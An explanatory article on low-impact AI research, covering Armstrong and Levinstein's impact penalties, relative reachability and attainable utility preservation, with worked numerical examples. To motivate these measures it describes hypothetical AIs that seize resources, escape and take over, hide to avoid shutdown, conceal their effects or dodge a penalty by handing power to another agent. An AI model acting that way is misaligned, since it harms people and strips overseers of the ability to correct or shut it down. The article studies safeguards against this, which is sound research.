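# Low-impact artificial intelligence and the bucket-of-water thought experiment

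## What is a low-impact AI?

A low-impact AI is an artificial intelligence built to achieve its goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Researchers proposed the idea as a safeguard for systems powerful enough to do serious damage during an ordinary task. It appeals mainly because nobody would first have to write down everything people value. Stuart Armstrong, who developed the idea from 2012 on at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at first called it "reduced impact".

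In *Reversible changes* (2019), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong gives the example of a robot that has to reach a destination and can get there by wading through a shallow pool. At the front of the pool stands a bucket of water, whose balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. A robot rewarded only for arriving quickly will go straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Armstrong asks whether the robot could undo the kick.

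### Why a goal gives no protection to what it omits

The robot in this scene ranks its plans only by arrival time. Two plans that differ only in what happens to the bucket get the same score, so the robot has no reason to leave it upright. If kicking the bucket saves half a second, the plan that includes the kick scores higher. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the same point with a robot that must move a box across a room and finds a vase of water in its path. A designer who rewards only moving the box implicitly gives the vase no value, and the robot may then break it for even a tiny advantage.

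How much damage a poorly specified goal does depends on how capable the AI is. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers three goals: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account, and curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would probably pursue these as its makers intended, by improving a production line, sorting incoming messages, or looking for compounds that attack only cancer cells. A very powerful AI has more options, and some of them fit the literal goal just as well or better. It could seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips and then start on the other planets, shut down the internet to end the spam, or kill the patient and destroy every cell in her body to eliminate the cancer. A naive version of the paperclip goal requires the takeover, because more paperclips always score higher.

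Limiting an AI's goal to, say, ten paperclips limits its impact less than one might expect. An AI that has made ten paperclips can never be completely certain that it has, and counting again or building a better counting machine would always raise the probability a little. The goal doesn't penalize this extra effort. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes among its problems for further research how to request ten paperclips without also requesting that the whole universe be used to slightly improve the odds of success.

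### Two remedies

One fix is to add the missing things to the goal, for example by subtracting points if the robot breaks the vase. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to think of every such disruption in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein describe how the list grows with the power of the AI. It might begin with a ban on killing people or inadvertently causing their deaths. A more capable AI would also need bans on imprisoning people, making them less happy, and reducing their free will or their sense of it. What they call the "Friendly AI" approach tries to spell out these safety conditions in as much detail as possible, while other researchers hope that an AI could learn them from feedback. Under either method, the AI has no reason to protect anything that is left out, as with the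 bucket.

In the low-impact approach, the designers state the task, and every other change to the world counts against the AI. Such an AI would make a few more paperclips, filter a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells, and otherwise do nothing disruptive. This gives some protection even against harms that nobody foresaw, because they are also changes to the world.

Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to think this crude rule might work. Side effects, meaning changes that the task did not require, tend to be bad because people have already arranged the world partly to their liking. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture, so a solution for one might also work for the other.

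The rule is still crude, since it penalises welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Amodei and colleagues concede that a side effect everyone likes is no reason for concern, and that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests. Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that they want a low *negative* impact, and settle for low impact in general because nobody can define the negative effects ahead of time. The approach therefore depends on the size of a change being easier to define than its badness. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) hope that a low-impact objective will be easier to give an AI than the full range of human values. Armstrong later used the bucket to argue that the size of a change cannot be separated so neatly from its badness.

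### The task goal and the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the goal of a low-impact AI as one formula:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task goal, a number that rises as the AI does its job better. R is the penalty, a number that grows with the AI's impact on the world. The weight μ sets how much a unit of impact counts against the task. The AI chooses the plan that makes U largest. Armstrong and Levinstein add that separating u from R makes the goal fairly easy for people to understand, because u can stay simple and the purpose of R is plain.

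The formula fails unless u has an upper limit. Suppose that doing nothing earns the AI a score of u₀ and no penalty. The AI will then prefer some plan to doing nothing only if u − μR is greater than u₀, which is the same as saying

R < (u − u₀) / μ

If u has no upper limit, a plan that yields enough paperclips can outweigh any amount of destruction. But if u has a maximum, u_max, no plan with a penalty above (u_max − u₀)/μ can beat doing nothing. Armstrong's early example was an AI that earns one point per paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any more. With μ at 1 and no clips made by default, this AI would reject every plan with a penalty above 1,000, however many clips the plan produced.

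Armstrong and Levinstein add that the AI should be able to get close to the maximum without much difficulty. If the last few points were very hard to gain, the AI would have a motive to take drastic measures, and only the penalty would discourage it. The penalty R, by contrast, must have no upper limit. If it stopped growing at some level of damage, damage beyond that level would add nothing to the penalty.

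The limit on u and the penalty also work only in combination. The AI with ten paperclips had a limited goal but could still keep counting forever. Raising the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds less than a thousandth of u_max, so an AI with a penalty has reason to stop counting as soon as the penalty for counting more would exceed that gain.

This leaves open how to compute the penalty R, which is the hard part, and how to choose its weight μ. The AI does nothing if μ is too large, and behaves almost as if it had no penalty if μ is too small.

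### States, actions and values

Much of the later work on impact belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by receiving numerical rewards. The robot at the pool can illustrate all of the field's small vocabulary.

A *state* describes the world at one moment, including details such as the robot's position and whether the bucket is standing. An *action* is something the agent can do in a single time step, and it takes the world from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance. The *no-op* is the action that represents doing nothing. For a robot this could mean keeping every motor still, and Naiff and Goel give the empty string as an example for an AI that outputs text. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state the agent might be in.

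The *reward* is the number that the agent receives at each step. Agents usually give less weight to rewards that come later. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state for a given goal is the total discounted reward that an agent starting there could expect if it followed the best possible policy for that goal. Once the bucket has gone into the pool, for example, the state may have a high value for the goal of reaching the destination but a value of zero for the goal of keeping that particular water in that bucket. Some of the best-known measures of impact compare the values of a state for many goals at once.

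In an invented example, the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before, and γ is 0.9. The route through the bucket takes three steps and is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A detour takes five steps and is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so a robot with no penalty takes the short route. If R is 1 when the robot knocks over the bucket and 0 otherwise, the short route is worth 0.73 − μ and the detour is still worth 0.59. The robot then goes around the bucket whenever μ is above roughly 0.14. If there were no detour, the robot would knock over the bucket at any μ below 0.73 and stay where it was at any μ above that.

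The example assigns a penalty of 1 to the spilled bucket by hand, so it still relies on the old method of listing harms, only in a new notation. A general rule for R would have to produce a suitable penalty without anyone first listing the spilled bucket as a harm.

### Where the idea came from

Armstrong published his first proposals in posts in 2012 and 2013, partly to ask for help with the mathematics. He observed that the most important fact about a very powerful AI is its goal, because that goal will decide what the future looks like. If an AI has little impact, its goal should matter little, and the world should look much the same whether or not anybody switched it on. He hoped that reduced-impact AIs would give people time to correct their mistakes and perhaps help them build something better, though he did not present the idea as a full solution to AI safety.

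Bostrom's book introduced a similar proposal, called "domesticity", to a much wider readership. It is one of his methods for making an AI safe by choosing its motives, and it involves giving the AI goals that limit the range of things it would interfere with. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on that part of the book, compares this to taming wild animals into dogs and cats. Armstrong's paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein collected several ways of defining R. The paper is dated 2015, but later authors often date it to 2017, when it appeared on the preprint server arXiv.

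By then the idea had entered mainstream machine learning. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and two American universities, included "avoiding negative side effects" in their list of five practical research problems and credited Armstrong's 2012 post with an informal version of it. Armstrong and Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence, but Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios invited needless speculation and wrote about an office cleaning robot. They also suggested an experiment in which a researcher would give an agent a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a toy environment filled with obstacles such as vases. The researcher would rearrange the obstacles for every trial and see whether the agent could learn to leave them alone without being explicitly told to.

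### Two strawberries and nothing else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came up with the most demanding version of the request. In the wording that Naiff and Goel trace to a 2018 Twitter post of his, an AI must place on a particular plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, "and do nothing else". According to them, success would show that the AI was powerful, because copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology; that its makers could steer it, because it did this task and no other; and that it was safe, because it took no unnecessary harmful action along the way. Research on low impact focuses on the clause "and do nothing else".

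That clause requires something other than good values. An AI that cared about people and could build a strawberry from its cells up would have strong reasons to go on and cure diseases, but to pass the test it would have to stop once the strawberry was on the plate.

The AI cannot obey the "nothing else" clause literally. It must get the matter for the strawberries from somewhere, it will probably have to invent new tools, and its machinery will use power and give off heat. The clause can only mean "nothing else important", so the AI needs a numerical measure of importance. Counting changes will not provide one because, as Armstrong and Levinstein observe, everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the differences keep multiplying for as long as the future lasts.

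## How did Armstrong and Levinstein propose to measure impact?

Armstrong and Levinstein call this endless spread of small physical differences the "fundamental challenge" of low impact. Armstrong had illustrated it in a 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, with a plant in his back garden. Within eight minutes, the plant's effects reach the sun, and the atoms there are in different positions than if he had grown another species. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, a slight shift to the left in the US president's atoms matters little, but the AI escaping and eliminating all humans matters a lot.

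### Only predictable differences count

A trivial act can also have a large effect by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice, and Alice narrowly beats Bob. The breakfast decided the election, but they don't want to call it high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close vote.

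They therefore compare probabilities that the AI estimates before it acts. If the AI gives Alice a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the voter eats, the choice of breakfast adds nothing to the penalty, even if it turns out to be decisive. An AI that could foresee the vote, and served apricots to get Alice elected, would expect its action to change the result and would be penalised for the change. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the AI's limited foresight useful because it separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. Naiff and Goel agree that a measure of impact should count only what the AI can predict. They point out that even lifting a finger can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so lead to the birth of a genetically different person.

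The order of the calculation also matters. In his 2012 post, Armstrong has the AI estimate the probability of an outcome with the AI at work, then without it, and only then subtract. His reason is that the AI's activity could divert a hurricane unpredictably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hurricane will hit one of 100 towns and the AI's activity will divert it from one town to another. Each town has a 1 per cent chance of being hit in either case, so subtracting the estimates gives zero for every town. If the AI instead estimated the differences directly, it would find that two towns have completely different fates in the two futures, and the penalty would be large even though the AI could not tell which towns they were.

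### Making the AI's absence a real possibility

Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the AI is turned on, and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it stays off. P(A | X) is the probability of an outcome A given X. Researchers have considered several baselines, and Armstrong and Levinstein use the world given ¬X. R should be small when the world given X is similar to that baseline.

P(A | ¬X) is the probability that A and ¬X both occur, divided by the probability of ¬X. If the AI were certain to start, this would mean dividing by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the starting signal along a wire that runs through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal and preventing the AI from starting. The chance can be as small as the designers like, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition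 is.

Even with the wire, if the AI failed to start, its makers would probably try again, and the ¬X world would then contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to separate work on how an AI could disregard such attempts. People might also act differently because they could see that the AI was running, so Armstrong and Levinstein would put it in a sealed box. They rely on the penalty to restrain the AI and use the box only to hide whether it is on, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions.

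The first successful low-impact AI would have a social impact just by being the first. Armstrong set this problem aside in his 2012 post, tentatively suggesting that researchers could commit to a million different experiments so that no single run would matter much.

### The exploding box

The early version of the comparison uses two AIs. A "master" AI can only write the source code for a "disciple" AI that will act in the world. The code passes along a wire, where a random event either leaves it intact or erases it. The master receives a penalty based on how much the future depends on that event.

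In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013), Armstrong imagined the disciple in a box that was going to explode. The master writes the disciple's code, and a random event decides whether it is successfully copied into the box. If it is, the disciple starts up and can build a paperclip with nobody watching. The explosion then destroys the paperclip and everything else in the box.

The master could write a program that makes a paperclip and waits for the explosion. The explosion would leave only debris, and the rest of the world would be much the same whether or not the copying had worked. If the master instead wrote a program that breaks out and converts the planet into paperclips, the success of the copying would be the most important fact about the future. The penalty therefore gives the master a reason to write the program that stays in the box.

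Armstrong called the example unrealistic and asked readers for reasons it would fail even in principle. It has no practical use as it stands, because nobody gets the paperclip. The explosion removes the traces of the disciple's activity, since the worlds given X and ¬X could hardly look alike if those traces remained. By November he had replaced this with a less violent arrangement, and noted with satisfaction that he no longer needed to surround his AIs with clouds of chaotic antimatter.

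### Twenty billion questions

An AI can't compare the two futures in complete detail. Any fully described world w either contains the running AI or doesn't, so either P(w | ¬X) or P(w | X) is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore coarse-grain the worlds, treating them as the same when they agree on a chosen list of features. The features they suggest include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's 2012 list included the ticket prices of travelling circuses and how much pesticide farmers use on strawberries.

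The list should contain millions or billions of such variables, as different from one another as possible. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. All worlds with the same values form one "cell". If V_w stands for the list of values in world w, the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

To compute it, the AI estimates how likely each cell is with and without itself, and takes the largest difference.

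Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI works with its own estimates. The definitions don't have to be exact either. The designers could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the output of a particular wire. In worlds without a stock exchange, the wire would carry something else, perhaps noise, which would still sort those worlds into cells. But the list must leave out anything tied too directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which would immediately reveal X. The whole county's consumption would probably hide it.

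Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become harder for the AI to find as the list of variables grows, because the number of cells grows exponentially. With 300 yes-or-no variables, there are 2³⁰⁰ cells, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

An example that is not in their paper suggests that their formula works against this. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall in any of N cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to fall in any of N completely different cells. The AI has ruled out every cell that was possible without it, so its impact could hardly be greater. Yet each of these cells' probabilities changes by only 1/N, so R, the largest change, is also 1/N. If N is a billion, R is one billionth. An AI that only shifts the odds between two cells from 50–50 to 60–40 gets a penalty of 0.1, which is a hundred million times greater.

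The formula would detect an AI that forces the world into one cell, since the probability of that cell would rise to nearly 1. It fails when the future remains uncertain after the AI has changed it. R can't be larger than the probability of the most likely cell, and that probability tends to fall as the designers add variables. R also can't exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty with no upper limit. The weight μ would have to be large enough to make up for both limits.

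They mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work. The 2012 post adds up the differences over all cells, and in the example above half of that sum equals 1, its highest possible value, however large N is. But extra variables can only increase the sum, and with enough of them, many slight differences can bring it close to its highest value. Naiff and Goel restate the measure as the expected gap between the values of the variables themselves. This doesn't shrink with the number of cells, but it averages the gap directly, so unpredictable hurricanes would count again.

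Naiff and Goel argue that the variables can't be found automatically by moving from atoms up to large objects such as animals, mountains and planets. They take their argument from Armstrong. An AI might work out that its actions had put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that in a billion years the planets would be in noticeably different orbits. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that the choice of variables has to reflect what people care about.

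Even a good list of variables offers little protection against an AI that has already taken over, since it could set them to any values it chose. Armstrong and Levinstein intend the measure to stop the AI before that point. Yudkowsky objected that, under the 2012 version, an AI might need enormous power just to hold all the variables in place.

### How much it matters to know X

Another proposal uses the value of information. If a powerful AI is about to transform the world, whether it was turned on is among the most useful facts anyone could know about the future. If the AI has a low impact, that fact should not be unusually useful.

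In his 2012 post, Armstrong tried to state this in terms of the evidence the AI already holds, but the garden plant raised the same problem again. The name of the next US president seems more important than the species of the plant, but the two facts matter equally to an observer who wants to track every particle, because both eventually affect everything. Armstrong thought a realistic AI would avoid this problem by working with summaries such as temperature and pressure, which is effectively another way of coarse-graining.

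Armstrong thought it more promising to ask whether X changes the *relative* importance of other facts. In a world without a superintelligent AI, the name of the next president matters more than the existence of a complicated pattern of lights and sounds that could control a human mind. If a superintelligent AI is trying to take over within the year, the order is reversed, because the election may never happen and the AI can use the pattern. To seize power and still pass this test, an AI would have to rely only on facts that were going to be important anyway, and in the right proportions. Armstrong thought this would be immensely hard even for a superintelligence, but admitted he had no clear way to measure the importance of a fact.

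The later paper measures it with utility functions, which assign a number to each possible world according to how good it is by some standard. Let 𝒰 be a large set of them and F a large set of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. Then

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S within F of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where E is an expected value and S is any selection of the facts. The selections matter because effects can cancel out on average. A dam might help a valley in wet years and harm it equally in dry ones, so that its expected effect is zero. Once S includes the fact that the year is dry, the harm appears.

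The measure depends heavily on what is in 𝒰. Armstrong and Levinstein want it to contain more or less everything that people may really care about, plus many other utility functions to cover unforeseen gaps. They would exclude any function that depends directly on X. One option they suggest is to let the AI or another superintelligence choose functions that probably include humans' actual and potential utility functions. The designers would then have to trust a superintelligence with this choice before they had a safe one. The formula also has no common scale for the utility functions. Multiplying one of them by a thousand leaves its ranking of worlds unchanged but makes its contribution to R a thousand times larger, so it may outweigh the rest.

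### Undetectability

Armstrong and Levinstein count an AI's impact as low if an observer in the future could not tell whether the AI ever existed. Similarly, if someone lived in London in the 19th century and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little effect on the world.

Armstrong worked out the idea in November 2013 in *Reduced impact AI*. The AI operates in a private room, and after an hour its makers overwrite its mind and give the room a vigorous shake. The examination takes place 50 years later, but only hypothetically. It covers a thin slice of the future, including the position and velocity of every particle, which the examiner knows with some imprecision. The imprecision is essential, because in a deterministic universe perfect data would reveal the whole past. The examiner is an idealised version of the AI with almost unlimited time and memory. If g is the data in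 the slice, the penalty is

R = E′[P(g | X) / P(g | ¬X)]

P is the examiner's probability, and E′ is the real AI's best estimate, at the time it acts, of what the examiner would find. Both also depend on background knowledge, which the formula omits. A ratio near 1 means the data are no evidence that the AI existed. If the universe is full of paperclips, the ratio is enormous. Armstrong remarked that, without a task goal, this is a very complicated way of getting an AI to do nothing.

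One reader suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Others replied that it would also have to deal with the light that had escaped into space. They proposed examining a longer interval of time, or using more precise data far from the Earth.

Every machine leaves some evidence that it ran, since even a harmless computer gives off some radiation. Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, described a measure of impact he had developed with Yudkowsky. Two computers run in similarly shielded rooms. One calculates the digits of the number e until its operators delete the program, and the other runs a paperclip-making AI. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence tries to work out whether each computer was turned on, sampling random data about the universe until the evidence favours one answer by 90 to 1. The paperclip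 AI has reduced impact if the superintelligence needs as much data to reach those odds for the AI as for the program calculating e.

Armstrong noticed that the AI could exploit a loophole by taking over, finding out whether the other program had run, and spreading the news across the universe. The AI and the other program would then be equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence about the program that was not also evidence about the AI, but thought the point needed more work.

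In their paper, Armstrong and Levinstein keep the random sampling but drop the second computer. The examiner sees a share ρ of the slice's data, and they define R as the smallest ρ at which the examiner's evidence should favour X over ¬X, or ¬X over X, by more than 10 to 1. They call the figure of 10 somewhat arbitrary.

Used as a penalty, this quantity would be larger for an AI that had less impact. The paper doesn't mention this problem, but two invented examples show it. If an AI has filled the universe with paperclips, the examiner might need only a millionth of the data to detect it, so R is 0.000001. If an AI has made one paperclip and left hardly any trace, the examiner might need half the data, so R is 0.5. An AI that maximises u − μR would therefore get a penalty 500,000 times larger for making one paperclip than for filling the universe with them.

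Using 1/R as the penalty fixes the error. The takeover then gets a penalty of 1,000,000 and the single paperclip gets 2, and the penalty has no upper limit, as Armstrong and Levinstein require. An AI that the examiner could not detect even with all the data would get a penalty of zero. The 2013 ratio already rises with impact, so the mistake is in the paper's formula and does not affect the idea behind it.

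### The shape of the future

The remaining proposal compares the probability distributions over future worlds with and without the AI, and needs no variables, utility functions or examiners. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that without a powerful AI, probability would be spread over many different worlds. A powerful, unrestrained AI would push the world towards the few outcomes that suit its goal, making the distribution narrow and peaked. The penalty could therefore compare general features of the two distributions, such as their means, variances and peaks. Some of these features depend on how one measures the distance between worlds, so ideally the distributions should look alike under many different measures.

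The drawback of this simplicity is that two distributions can have the same shape and nothing else in common. In the earlier example with N equally likely cells, the distributions with and without the AI are both flat, so comparing their peaks would show no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI might produce a distribution that is formally similar to the original but in practice describes a world tightly optimised for the AI's goal. They hope that a sufficiently thorough statistical description would reveal this.

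The standard way to measure how far one distribution Q departs from another, P, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over all worlds. If any world has positive probability under P and zero probability under Q, the fraction has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. This always happens when P is the distribution given ¬X and Q is the distribution given X, because every world in which the gas blocked the signal is possible given ¬X and impossible given X. An AI would therefore receive the same infinite penalty whether it made one paperclip or destroyed the Earth.

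Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other divergences, which have an upper limit, might do better, but leave open whether they would work. An upper limit alone isn't enough. For example, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability never exceeds 1, but without coarse-graining it equals 1 for every plan, because no fully described world is possible under both X and ¬X.

In 2012 Armstrong had instead considered the length of descriptions. If the AI has a low impact, then given a full description of the future with the disciple, it should take very few extra words to describe the future without the disciple. But the shortest description of the future with the disciple might be just the master's source code and a statement that the copying had worked, however drastic the results. He would therefore require every description to be considerably shorter than that, which might mean losing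 some detail.

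## Can impact be measured by what stays possible afterwards?

Armstrong and Levinstein's measures compare the world with the AI to the world without it, so somebody has to choose the features or utility functions for the comparison. From 2018 on, reinforcement learning researchers tried comparing what an agent can still do. On this approach, breaking a vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it any more, rather than because it changes countless physical details. The plant in Armstrong's garden is no longer a problem either, because the atoms it displaces in the sun don't affect anyone's options.

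### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest version penalises an agent for doing something it can't undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

V_y(x) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is the discount factor. Reachability is therefore the value of x for the goal of getting to y, with a reward of 1 on arrival. It equals 1 if the agent is already in y, γ if y is one step away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If γ is 1, the number of steps stops mattering and reachability is just the probability of ever arriving.

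Let s be the current state and b the baseline state, meaning the state with which the agent's effects are compared. The *unreachability* penalty is

R = 1 − V_b(s)

With γ at 0.9, the agent is penalized 0.1 for moving a vase that it could put back in one step, and 1 for breaking it. With γ at 1, the agent is penalized only for irreversible changes, so moving the vase carries no penalty.

Earlier work on safe exploration often used reachability as a strict rule, forbidding any action that made the starting state too hard to reach. Krakovna and colleagues object that such a rule would stop a robot from ever making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a penalty instead of a ban, the robot can break eggs when the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't walk through a vase to save half a second.

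But unreachability penalizes small and large irreversible changes equally. Breaking one vase or a hundred makes the baseline state unreachable, so R is 1 in both cases. This is dangerous whenever the task requires something irreversible. Once the robot has cracked the first egg, it has incurred the maximum penalty, and setting fire to the kitchen wouldn't increase it.

Krakovna and colleagues give a less dramatic case of a robot that has to push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box sideways, it can push the box back later, but it will end up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. If it pushes the box into a corner, the box is stuck permanently. Both moves get a penalty of 1, so the robot takes whichever is quicker.

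### Adding up what is lost

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, looks at every state the world could be in and asks how much harder each has become to reach:

R = (1/|S|) Σ over y in S of max(V_y(b) − V_y(s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states in it. For each state y, the formula takes how reachable y is from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is from the agent's current state. Gains in reachability are set to zero, and R is the average of the results over all states.

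An invented world with three states shows the difference. A vase can be intact, chipped or shattered. In one step, the agent can chip an intact vase or shatter an intact or chipped one, but it can't repair anything. With γ at 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From a vase that is | to intact | to chipped | to shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| chipped | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| shattered | 0 | 0 | 1 |

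If the agent does nothing, the vase stays intact, so the first row is the baseline. Unreachability gives chipping and shattering the same penalty of 1, because the agent can't get back to an intact vase from either state. Relative reachability penalizes shattering more. Chipping makes only the intact state unreachable, so R is 1/3 (about 0.33). Shattering makes both the intact and chipped states unreachable, so R is (1 + 0.9)/3 (about 0.63).

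It matters that the formula compares the states one at a time. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising any drop in *empowerment*, a related quantity that measures how much control an agent has over its future. But suppose an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, destroys it and puts a vase in its place. The agent may have as much control as before, only over different things, so its empowerment need not drop. Relative reachability counts the loss of every state with sushi in it, and the new states with a vase don't offset that loss.

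The formula is less sensitive to the size of the damage than the three-state example suggests. Suppose there are a hundred vases, each either intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out half of all states, so R is 0.5. Breaking a second rules out half of the remainder, and R rises to 0.75. After ten vases R is above 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. An agent whose task required it to break ten vases would have almost no reason to spare the rest.

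Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight. In the three-state world, losing access to the pile of shards would count as much as losing access to the intact vase. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also consider the exact calculation unworkable beyond simple grid worlds, because it covers every pair of states, and a world with only a million states has a trillion pairs. They suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

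### Attainable utility preservation

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. An owner might instead want as many intact vases as possible, and each broken vase then lowers the best achievable total by one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) allows goals of any kind. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards that it uses only to compute the penalty.

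The argument starts from how people design rewards in practice. Designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, they notice a mistake and correct it, and the cycle repeats. If a factory robot with a badly written reward breaks an expensive machine, correcting the reward afterwards will not bring back the machine. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the *correct* goal, even though neither it nor its designers yet know what that goal is.

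Turner and colleagues believe an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one as well, because abilities tend to rise and fall together. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, even though hiking has nothing to do with flying. Breaking a machine makes it harder to produce every kind of widget it could have made. In the researchers' small test worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough.

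For each auxiliary reward i, let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best to maximise reward i. Let ∅ be the no-op. The penalty for action a is

R = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where both sums run over the auxiliary rewards. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects for each goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator is the total of what it could achieve after doing nothing. An action that destroyed its ability to pursue any of the auxiliary goals would get a penalty of exactly 1, and so would an action that doubled its prospects for all of them. Turner and colleagues write λ for the weight μ and say that, loosely, it expresses how wrong the designers think the task reward might be.

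They divide by the total because the units of a reward are arbitrary. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the numerator without changing what the agent can do, and the division cancels this out. The division doesn't help if only one reward is on a much larger scale, because that reward would dominate both sums. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has the same weakness. Dividing each difference by its own baseline value would avoid this problem.

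AUP needs one set of values for each auxiliary reward rather than one for each pair of states, so it should be easier to apply in large worlds. The values could come from earlier training. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. When it moves on to a more ambitious job, it keeps what it has learned about those goals and incurs a penalty for anything that affects them, even if nobody foresaw the accident.

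Poorly chosen auxiliary rewards can still leave damage unpenalized. If the only auxiliary goal in the three-state world were a shattered vase, chipping the vase would carry no penalty, since a chipped vase is as easy to shatter as an intact one.

### Why a gain in ability counts as impact

Relative reachability ignores gains, but AUP penalises them as much as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that this is needed because people must remain able to correct the agent, even though nobody minds if it gets better at pursuing the correct goal. Suppose the factory robot predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. Once off, it can't achieve anything, so all its auxiliary values would be zero. If it hides in the factory instead, these values stay high. Hiding is therefore a gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty that counted only losses would not apply to it. Using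 the absolute difference penalises hiding heavily, provided the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

Turner's more general reason comes from his view of what impact is. People call an event a bad impact on them if it makes them less able to achieve their goals. Leaving out the word "bad", he defines impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves nearly all other projects as feasible as they were, whereas turning the planet into paperclips uses up the matter and energy that every other project would need. An AI that took over a bank or greatly improved its own intelligence would also have a large impact, even before it harmed anyone, because it could then achieve almost any goal more easily, which is what people ordinarily call having power.

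Armstrong and Levinstein's measure compares how well things are expected to go according to each utility function, while AUP compares how well the agent could do if it tried. If an AI quietly copied the keys to every building in a city but had no plan to use them, this would greatly change what the AI could do while hardly changing what anyone should expect to happen.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses alone would. For instance, a robot that tidied a storeroom would make hundreds of later jobs easier, and it would be penalised for each of those jobs that was among its auxiliary goals.

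Turner's definition also concerns people's ability to achieve their goals, but the formula uses the agent's ability as a stand-in. For example, a robot without hands can't put flowers in a vase whether the vase is intact or broken, so its value for that goal is zero either way. If the vase breaks, the owner can no longer use it, but the penalty doesn't count that loss. Because the formula measures only the agent's own ability, an agent can also evade AUP in some cases by giving power to a second agent.

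Naiff and Goel object that attainable utility seems to conflate impact with utility, which they consider related but distinct. Their example is an AI that restrains a person it suspects of planning a crime. The net value may be close to zero, but the impact is high. The objection is stronger against a measure with a single utility function than against AUP. AUP compares each auxiliary goal separately and adds up the absolute differences, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another. But AUP still doesn't count the restraint as impact unless some auxiliary goal depends on that person's freedom.

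### One formula

Relative reachability and AUP look rather different, but Krakovna and colleagues showed that both are weighted sums of differences in value, and Naiff and Goel organise their review of these measures in the same way:

R = Σ w_i f(V_i(b) − V_i(s))

Here i runs over a set of goals, V_i is the value of a state for goal i, w_i is the weight of that goal, and f determines which differences count. If f(d) is max(d, 0), only losses count. If f(d) is |d|, gains count as well.

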